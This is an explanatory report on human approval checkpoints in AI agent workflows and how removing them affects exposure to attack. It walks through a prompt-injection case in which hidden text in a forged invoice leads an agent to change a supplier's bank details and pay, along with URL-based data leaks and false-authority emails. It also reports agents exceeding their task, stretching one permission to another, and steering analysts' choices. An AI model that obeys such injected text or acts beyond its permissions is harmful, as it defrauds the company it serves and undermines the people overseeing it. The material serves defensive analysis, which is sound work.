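# Human checkpoints in AI agent workflows and exposure to cyber attack

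## What is a human checkpoint in an AI agent workflow?

A human checkpoint is a point where work cannot continue or take effect until a person has reviewed it. Offices used checkpoints long before AI, such as a second signature on a large cheque or a colleague's review of a code change before it reaches customers. Checkpoints have become a cyber security matter because organisations now give whole sequences of work to AI agents, which can run from start to finish without waiting for a person.

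An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Definitions differ in detail. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists common features rather than an agreed definition. Agents plan, decide and act over multiple steps with some independence. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom add that organisations intend these systems to run without continuous human intervention. An agentic workflow is a business or technical process in which an agent carries out some or all of the steps.

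### From reading to acting

Suppose a company sets an agent to work on its invoices mailbox. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text containing the company's standing instructions, the task, a list of available tools and the newest email. The model reads this text and works out a next step. If that step needs action, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as opening an attachment, updating a record or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads again. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which the agent plans, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory and repeats until it reaches the goal.

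The model only writes the request, and other software executes it. A company can place a person or ordinary code between these two steps, with the power to refuse the request.

The trouble starts when the model reads the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. A database can keep commands separate from data. Used properly, that separation prevents SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. A language model has no such separation. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

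This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads make it serve an attacker's purpose. Developers can make it rarer, for instance by training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data, or by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that any such method will ever prevent it completely, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

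An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by calling the wrong tool or giving the right tool the wrong input. Cisco's security research group, Talos, points out that an agent may destroy or expose data while completing its task, and recommends that someone judge each critical step by its consequences, separately from whether it serves the goal. A reviewer who does this can reject a bad payment without knowing whether it resulted from forgery or a misread digit.

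### One invoice, four people

In a mid-sized company, for example, a clerk enters a supplier invoice in the accounting system. If the bank details differ from those on file, a second person checks the change, perhaps by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. A manager approves the expense, and the treasury department, which holds the bank access, releases the money. Accountants call this principle separation of duties, which means that whoever prepares a sensitive action may not also approve it.

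Now let one agent do it end to end.

| Step | What a person can notice and stop | What happens when one agent does every step |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk enters the invoice | An odd supplier, an order nobody remembers | The agent extracts the fields; no person reads the invoice |
| Second person checks changed bank details | A supplier who, on the phone, knows nothing of the change | The agent updates the record from the same email that asked for the change |
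| Manager approves | A cost the department never ordered | The agent matches the invoice to an order and marks it approved |
| Treasury releases the money | An unusual payee or amount in the day's batch | The agent submits the payment |

All four entries may still appear in the accounting system, each with a time and a user name, but they are no longer independent, because one hidden sentence in one PDF can now influence all four. The clerk's check is probably the easiest to lose without noticing, since the company pays clerks to enter data and no policy lists the problems they notice while doing it.

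Even in a workflow without AI agents, a manager who clears forty invoices on a Friday afternoon may read none of them because of approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests repeat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem among people who supervise agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look ordinary, because every action ran under a trusted identity.

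### Five moments for a reviewer

People can step in at different points in an agent's work, and the timing determines what they can still prevent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, treats "human in the loop" as a set of separate positions that differ in information, delay and workload.

The earliest checkpoint is plan approval. The agent lists its intended steps, and a person accepts, edits or refuses the list before anything happens. This can prevent harm if the harm is visible in the plan, but often it is not. An invoice agent's plan might read "open new invoices, match them to orders, pay those that match." The plan would be the same if one invoice carried a false account number, because the agent has not opened the invoice yet. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites an empirical study in which users trusted plausible-looking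 plans too readily, and concludes that the checkpoint belongs on the irreversible step.

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed tool call, and the call waits for the answer. Of all the checkpoint positions, this one gives a person the most direct power to prevent harm, provided the action that runs is the one they saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes a way to enforce that condition. Its plans have four types of step: retrieve, verify, human and act, where an "act" has an outside effect that the system cannot roll back by itself. Each human step specifies the action it protects, the competence the reviewer needs, the evidence they must see and the decisions open to them (approve, edit or reject). Before the action takes effect, software compares the recorded decision with the inputs, policy version and approved item that it fixed earlier, so a manager's approval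 of a €4,000 payment to one account does not authorise the same payment to another. However, a reviewer who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also notes.

Reviewing finished work before release, as treasury does with the day's payment batch, can prevent any harm the release would do. It cannot undo what the agent did while preparing the work, and may not reveal it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that in programming, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without necessarily leaving a trace in the code a developer later reviews. In the invoice case, the agent could already have mailed the supplier list to a stranger even if the batch is flawless. Designers can bring more of the work under this kind of review by making the agent prefer reversible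 steps, such as drafts, dry runs and staged execution. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists this preference among its practical means of oversight.

With live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt it. Whether this prevents harm or only limits it depends on how quickly the person reacts and how quickly the action finishes. Someone who sees an agent deleting ten thousand records one by one may stop it at three hundred, but nobody could stop a single instant transfer this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them.

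An audit takes place after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the actions it reviews. It can still stop an ongoing fraud, start a recovery, and lead someone to fix the gap before the next attempt. That may be enough if every action is reversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification rather than control when an agent informs a person only after doing something irreversible. Strictly speaking, neither monitoring nor audit is a checkpoint, because the agent does not pause for them, but security guidance usually groups them with approvals as points of human control.

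### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are commonly classified by whether the agent waits for a person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a consequential action before it runs. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent and can interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone, and people learn what it did from logs or the consequences. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of agent loops and finds that 36% include human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions and changes to live systems.

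Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to three traditions that have since merged: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* standard lets public agencies keep a person either in the loop or on it, and the two protect an instant payment very differently.

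Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale based on the user's role. An operator does the work and calls on the agent for help. For example, a clerk enters an invoice and asks the agent to find the matching order. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part at any time. A consultant leaves most of the planning and work to the agent, which asks for the consultant's expertise and preferences along the way. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over. An approver gets involved only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent, such as processing an invoice above €10,000. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

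Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. Both matter for security, and a company can change one without changing the other.

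The scale has weaknesses. Feng and colleagues note that when an agent needs only one simple approval to produce a result, its risk is close to that of an agent that needs no approval. They also leave open how an agent should recognise a consequential action and ask for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Prompt injection is a strong reason to agree, since hidden text that can steer the model's actions can presumably also steer its judgement about whether to ask. Wu and colleagues tried the scale's roles in a pilot questionnaire, but participants struggled to interpret them, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale.

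One organisation can also use several levels at once. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent completes password resets, access requests and similar tickets, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

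### Security exposure

Security exposure covers whether an attacker can reach the agent, whether a harmful action then goes through, and how much damage it does before someone stops it. IMDA uses the more familiar pair of likelihood and impact, where contact with outside systems raises likelihood, and wide permissions and irreversible actions raise impact. Splitting likelihood into reaching the agent and completing the action is useful here because a manager's approval step can stop payment of a forged invoice but can't keep the invoice out of the agent's mailbox.

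Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Attackers send 100 forged invoices with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys ten of them. If the second person blocks eight of those ten changes of bank details, a catch rate of 80%, two false payments leave the company. Without that person, ten do. In symbols, the expected loss is

N × p × (1 − c) × D

where N is the number of attempts that reach the agent, p the share that it obeys, c the reviewer's catch rate and D the average damage per success. The formula flatters the defender a little, since it treats c as fixed, and an attacker who learns what the reviewer looks at will adapt to it.

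D depends heavily on time and on whether anyone can reverse the act. Monitoring and audit mainly affect D. For example, reconciling payments daily instead of monthly cuts the time a fraudster has to make transfers from thirty days to one. An administrator can withdraw an attacker's access but can't bring back files the attacker copied during an afternoon with a working login. Password resets and access requests, which Dayos counts as fully reversible, are therefore reversible only in the narrow sense that an administrator can withdraw the access they gave.

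## How are checkpoints being removed in practice?

Checkpoints disappear from agentic workflows in four ways: vendors change a product's defaults, users grant standing permissions or switch the prompts off, companies run agents when nobody is there to ask, and reviewers stop reading the finished work. Most published figures concern programmers. The largest sets come from Anthropic, an AI company that can see how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. Because Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that replaces the human one, its interpretations of the figures call for more caution than the figures themselves.

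### A change of default

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In March 2026 it still asked for approval before doing either, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Users who tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, or turn off every prompt with a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously".

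On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Hall confirmed it on the day in *PSA* (2026). Users who had pinned another default kept it, and anyone can switch back. Large business customers at first had to opt in, but Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the three subscriptions, which presumably extends auto mode to many people who never write code.

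Under the new setting, users who used to approve each command lose the human checkpoint unless they object, while those who had already switched off the prompts gain a check if they accept it. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can list tools that no mode may approve automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

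### Standing permissions and skipped prompts

Many users had removed their own prompts long before August. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans, and takes the gap as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the two rates aren't closely comparable. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, which a careful reader would also approve, so the approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because most of them approved a plainly dangerous command.

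Some users remove checkpoints more deliberately, by adding allow rules to a settings file. Each rule lets a class of commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one by hand for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing Python is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user who allows Python in order to run a test script also allows any Python program the agent writes later.

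Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Its documentation recommends bypassing prompts only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent has little to damage. Security exposure depends heavily on what share of the bypassed sessions ran in such an environment, which the announcement does not give.

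People also seem to loosen control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage logs from late 2025 and early 2026, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Because the study compares users at different levels of experience, it may not show how any one person changes. People who reach 750 sessions within months may have been unusual from the start.

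### What developers report

Logs record clicks but not whether anyone read the prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then turning the recurring answers into a survey that 115 others completed. Of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could tick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

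Three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges than at other requests, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Time pressure made respondents less careful. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a sign that the user wants the same answer next time. The respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole.

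Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking separately about reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 67% among those who reviewed code less carefully, a difference that could be due to chance. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

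"At least one of seven" is a low threshold, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command may be sensible. Two other results are harder to excuse. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving without close review more than others did for six of the seven types. These are self-reports collected at one point in time, so they cannot show why. Still, they give little reason to expect that people who know the risks will read the prompts.

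### Nobody there to ask

A scheduled job starts at a set time, and a build pipeline automatically tests and packages software whenever a programmer submits a change. An agent running in either has no user at the screen. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, warns against assuming that such an agent will still pause before anything risky. It pauses for approval only if the builder has written that step. The permission prompts in a coding tool cover only what the agent does through that tool. If a grading program sends marks straight to the university's course system, the coding tool's permission rules don't apply.

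The builder then has to decide what happens to an action that would normally need a person's approval. Claude Code has one mode that refuses any action that would have caused a prompt and runs only what someone approved in advance, and a bypass mode that runs nearly everything. Refusal is safer, but an unforeseen refusal may leave an overnight job unfinished, and whoever has to restart it every day will be tempted to loosen the rules. The lecture's advice is never to assume permission because the operator is unavailable.

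Long runs also remove human checkpoints, though less formally. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase. At Gusto, a technology company serving small businesses, unattended jobs compile daily notes from code repositories, chat messages and task trackers. In auto mode, an automated reviewer still checks the agent's actions, but hours pass without a person checking them.

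### Finished work that nobody reads

Nuro's engineers review those pull requests in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review the finished changes. Without the earlier approvals, this last review has to catch the problems they would have caught, or at least those still visible in the result.

There is little evidence of companies formally abolishing human review of agent-written code, but the review seems to be getting less thorough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which teams merged AI-co-written pull requests faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than human-only ones. Cleaner code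 could explain some of that difference, but one interviewee with three hours to a deadline described testing the result and shipping it without reading any of the code.

Agents produce too much for people to realistically review in full, even where policy requires it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. One response is to review only a sample, as Dayos chose to do with the IT requests its agent closes on its own.

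### Little data outside software

Reliable figures for other kinds of work are scarce. The broadest come from the same Anthropic log study, which also examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are estimates because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, without information about any later review in the customer's system. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

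Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested professionals other than programmers, but on judgement calls rather than permissions. In the experiment, 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of influence than any survey. It suggests that a checkpoint can formally remain in place while the agent largely determines the answer, at least where several answers are reasonable.

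The remaining evidence is mostly interviews and anecdotes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies about how they reorganise work around AI, but it doesn't measure approvals. Vorwerck reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave all 550 employees Claude Code, connected to its sales, customer support and data systems. Nobody seems to have published the share of invoices, refunds or customer emails that agents now complete without a person's approval.

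### Why people remove them

The most immediate reason for removing checkpoints is to avoid interruptions. One of Salerno's interviewees said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

Stopping for approval is a bigger problem when one person runs several agents at once. The Nuro engineer usually keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when needed, which he could hardly do if each one stopped at every command. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents in the study of Anthropic's workforce spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and the share of sessions that employees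 spent managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%.

Such numbers make the human look like the problem. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Companies don't pay agents a salary, so the loss from waiting is the delay. Two hours matter a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others.

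Companies also remove checkpoints to increase output and reduce costs. Anthropic says that business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say that users were randomly assigned to auto mode, so the keenest users may have adopted it first, and the number of pull requests does not measure their value. Checkpoints take staff time, and so do some of the alternatives. Garner's engineers had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand, and a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability. Switching became cheaper when Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra text the automated reviewer processes. Anthropic also has an interest in longer runs, which it says make its models for long-running work more practical.

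### Does oversight end or move?

Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. On this view, the experienced users in its logs have changed how they oversee the agent. Newcomers who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code also returns some decisions to users by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

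Other evidence partly supports this. Half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents set limits before the agent starts, and 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works. The customers in Vorwerck's account keep manual control where a mistake would do harm. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If attention is limited, it is better spent on those actions than on repeated requests to list a folder. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but still worries about prompt injection.

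People interrupt agents mostly to steer the work, which weakens the argument. In Anthropic's logs, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Steering improves the work, but it may do little against an attack that doesn't visibly disrupt the task. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn in the logs lasted about 45 seconds, so a person who checks only between meetings will often find the action finished. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also treats the rise from 5% to 9% as small, stating that experienced users "don't intervene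 much more often".

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other safeguards. They tested 110 pairings of development activities and safeguards, and none showed a significant link. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more without close review. In Salerno's survey, 40.2% of respondents sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. Only 20% of Wu's respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so for most of the others, a later investigation would have little evidence to work from.

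## How does removing a checkpoint change the opportunities for attack?

Removing a checkpoint raises the share of attacks that succeed and lets a successful attack do more damage before anyone notices. It has little effect on how many attacks reach the agent. A checkpoint can also help the attacker when a defender's action has to wait for approval.

### One forged invoice, with and without a reviewer

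Suppose an attacker learns that a company buys its packaging from a firm called Harlow. The attacker emails the company's invoices mailbox a fake PDF invoice that copies Harlow's layout and is for a plausible amount, €18,400. In white text on the white background, the attacker writes that Harlow has changed banks, that the agent should update the supplier record before paying, and that the finance director has already agreed.

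The agent opens the PDF as part of its job. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores colour, so the model receives the hidden lines with the rest of the text. The model may well ignore or report them, but this time it follows them. It writes one tool call that replaces the account number in Harlow's record and another that submits the payment.

Without a checkpoint, both calls run within seconds. The invoice names a real supplier, and the payment matches the record. Because the record has been changed, payments for Harlow's genuine invoices also go to the attacker until Harlow asks why it hasn't been paid.

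With a checkpoint on changes of bank details, the first call waits for a clerk's approval. The clerk sees the old account number, the new one and the PDF, which has no visible text about a new bank. If the clerk phones Harlow on the number already on file, the attack fails and the company learns that someone is targeting it. If the clerk just clicks "approve", the company loses the money, as it would without the checkpoint.

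A checkpoint on the payment alone would come too late. The reviewer would compare the payment with the supplier record, and the two would match because the agent had already changed the record.

### Why the agent's own access is enough

Every harmful step in this example uses access that the company deliberately gave the agent, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into anything. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a program with more privileges into acting for them. A stranger who talks a hotel receptionist into handing over a room key does much the same thing.

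In ordinary software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for example by making the program check who made a request and what that person is allowed to do. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that no such fix will fully work, because they do not separate instructions from data.

Other controls therefore tend to miss the attack. The agent has permission to edit supplier records, the login is valid, and the payment is below the limit. A person reviewing the change can consider whether anyone at the company wanted it, which none of these controls test.

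Cisco Talos proposes that a compromised agent should expose no more than a compromised user would. The invoice agent fails that standard because it is designed to do every step. A criminal who took over the clerk's account could enter a false invoice but not approve or pay it, whereas one who took over the agent could do all three.

### The odds over many attempts

An attacker seldom has to stop at one invoice. Let p be the probability that an attempt makes the agent propose the harmful action, and let h be the reviewer's catch rate (the c in the earlier formula for expected loss). An attempt does harm only if the agent proposes the action and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p(1 − h). It fails with probability 1 − p(1 − h). If n attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next, the probability that at least one succeeds is

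1 − (1 − p(1 − h))^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the results are as follows.

| Reviewer | Catch rate h | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 5 | 14 |
| Inattentive | 0.136 | 99% | 4.3 | 16 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 39% | 0.5 | 139 |

The inattentive reviewer's catch rate of 13.6% comes from an experiment with human reviewers. An attacker facing such a reviewer has to send about two extra emails. The reviewer still prevents 13.6% of the losses on average, which may be worthwhile if each loss is small. But if a single success would be a disaster, because the agent can publish the whole customer database, the inattentive reviewer is close to useless. A reviewer would need a catch rate of about 99% to bring the chance of any success below 5%.

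The reviewer's value also depends on p. If p is 0.001, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 9.5% without a reviewer and 1% with the careful one. When attacks rarely fool the model, the reviewer cuts the risk almost in proportion to the catch rate.

Recent tests have found values of p both above and below 5%. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts against other developers' models, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant model and between 24% and 53% against most. An attack program that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios did much better than the fixed attacks. In coding tasks, 9.26% of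 its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.05% when an extra detector screened what the agent read. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the system's details and risk detection with each attempt.

A long run of failed attacks does not show that p is zero. Willison (2026) discussed a case of 6,000 failed injection attempts and still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The risk may remain even without such an attacker, because 6,000 failures and no successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a p of up to about 0.05%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

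### Where the formula misleads

Real attempts are rarely independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. In the coding test, at a success rate of 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts should succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the actual attempts did so in 18.

In an older result, the gap between the formula and the measured success rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

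The likely reason is that p averages over very different cases. Suppose half of all companies run agents that obey one attempt in ten, and the other half run agents that never obey. The average p is 5%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen company is only about half, because an attacker almost always succeeds against the first group and never against the second. A company that doesn't know which group it belongs to has little reason to be reassured by this.

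Some of the variation in the coding test may come from a safety filter that hands certain requests to an older model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded against another of its models, Claude Opus 5, without the extra detector. In September, when the test first included these hand-overs, the figure was 2.68%.

Attacks on many companies can also succeed or fail together. Anthropic notes that if an attack emailed to a thousand inboxes works, it compromises every agent that summarises the email. Suppose 100 companies run the same agent with the same settings, and an email has a 5% chance of fooling all the agents and otherwise fools none. The chance that at least one company loses money is 5%, compared with 99% if each agent had a separate, independent 5% chance of being fooled, but any loss hits all 100 companies. The average number of victims is five in either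 case. Separate human reviewers make a loss at all 100 companies less likely, because 100 clerks will rarely all miss the same forgery.

Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, argues that developers should test each defence against attackers who try to counter it, instead of against a fixed list of attack texts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that adjusted the context around its request, such as who was asking and on what authority, succeeded 96.7% of the time.

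Human reviewers also have weak spots that an attacker can learn. A clerk might catch nine kinds of forgery every time but always miss the tenth, a request that arrives as a reply in a genuine email thread. If all ten kinds arrive equally often, the clerk catches 90% of them. An attacker who discovers the gap will send only the tenth kind, and the clerk will catch none of them.

On the other hand, a caught attempt can give the attacker away. Suppose that after the first catch the company blocks the sender and warns its staff, which ends the campaign. The attack then succeeds only if the reviewer misses the very first harmful proposal. The probability is

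(1 − h) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

That is about 10% instead of 39% for the careful reviewer, but still 86% for the inattentive one. A company that considers the matter closed after each refusal loses most of this benefit.

David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal it. That warning is lost if a model ignores an attack without reporting it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the message the attacker wanted, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections, while a version trained to resist them flagged 54.6%.

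### How speed multiplies the damage

After the first success, the damage depends on how fast the agent works and how long it runs unnoticed:

damage = actions per minute × minutes until someone notices × damage per action

An agent that sends a stranger 30 customer records a minute, one per message, has sent 600 after 20 minutes and 43,200 after a day. If a person must approve each message and spends ten seconds on it, the rate falls to six a minute, and to zero when that person is not working. Even a reviewer who approves everything limits the damage by slowing the agent down. The attacker can get around this by making the agent put thousands of records in one message, which raises the damage per action.

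An attack can go unnoticed for a long time. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median for espionage cases was 122 days. At 30 records a minute, an attacker could take about 600,000 records in 14 days, which for many companies would be the entire database. Mandiant's figures cover intrusions of all kinds, and a hijacked agent may be easier or harder to detect.

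### Attacks that an approval step misses

Companies usually let agents read and search without approval because these actions change nothing, but Cisco Talos warns that an agent's internet queries can leak information. When an agent opens a web page, whoever runs the site sees the full address the agent requested. If hidden text gets the agent to open an address on the attacker's site that ends in a customer's account number, the attacker gets the number.

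An email can start such a leak without any action by the victim. SecurityWeek's *The Wild West of Agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed this and that Microsoft has since fixed. If nobody has to approve an action, h is zero for that action, however careful the reviewers are.

An approval step can also fail when the company permits the type of action but the request relies on false information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The company permits refunds and the email contains no suspicious command, so whether the refund should be paid depends on whether the department head really approved it.

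For one study, researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had never given, for instance that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to reply. Two prompt-injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also gave the emails to an agent whose user had asked only for a summary. The agent still replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained the false claim and 49.8% of those that didn't. The claim therefore added little, and the larger problem was that the agent overstepped its task about half the time. This supports an approval prompt for sending mail, even where nobody expects an attack.

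Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind. A rule that rejects all claims of approval also rejects the true ones, and the agent has no evidence to tell true claims from false ones. A human reviewer who sees only the email has no more evidence than the agent, and may approve a false refund in good faith. The reviewer needs a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a conversation with the department head. In the invoice example, the clerk's phone call provided most of the protection.

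Agents can also treat permission for one action as permission for another. In the same study, they did this in up to 65% of cases when a single message contained several requests. A manager who approves a supplier's invoice might therefore unknowingly lead the agent to send a contract requested in the same email.

### When the defender has to wait

Requiring approval for the agent's actions reduces damage by lowering the number of actions it can take per minute. Requiring approval for the defender's response increases damage, because the attack continues after it is detected until someone stops it.

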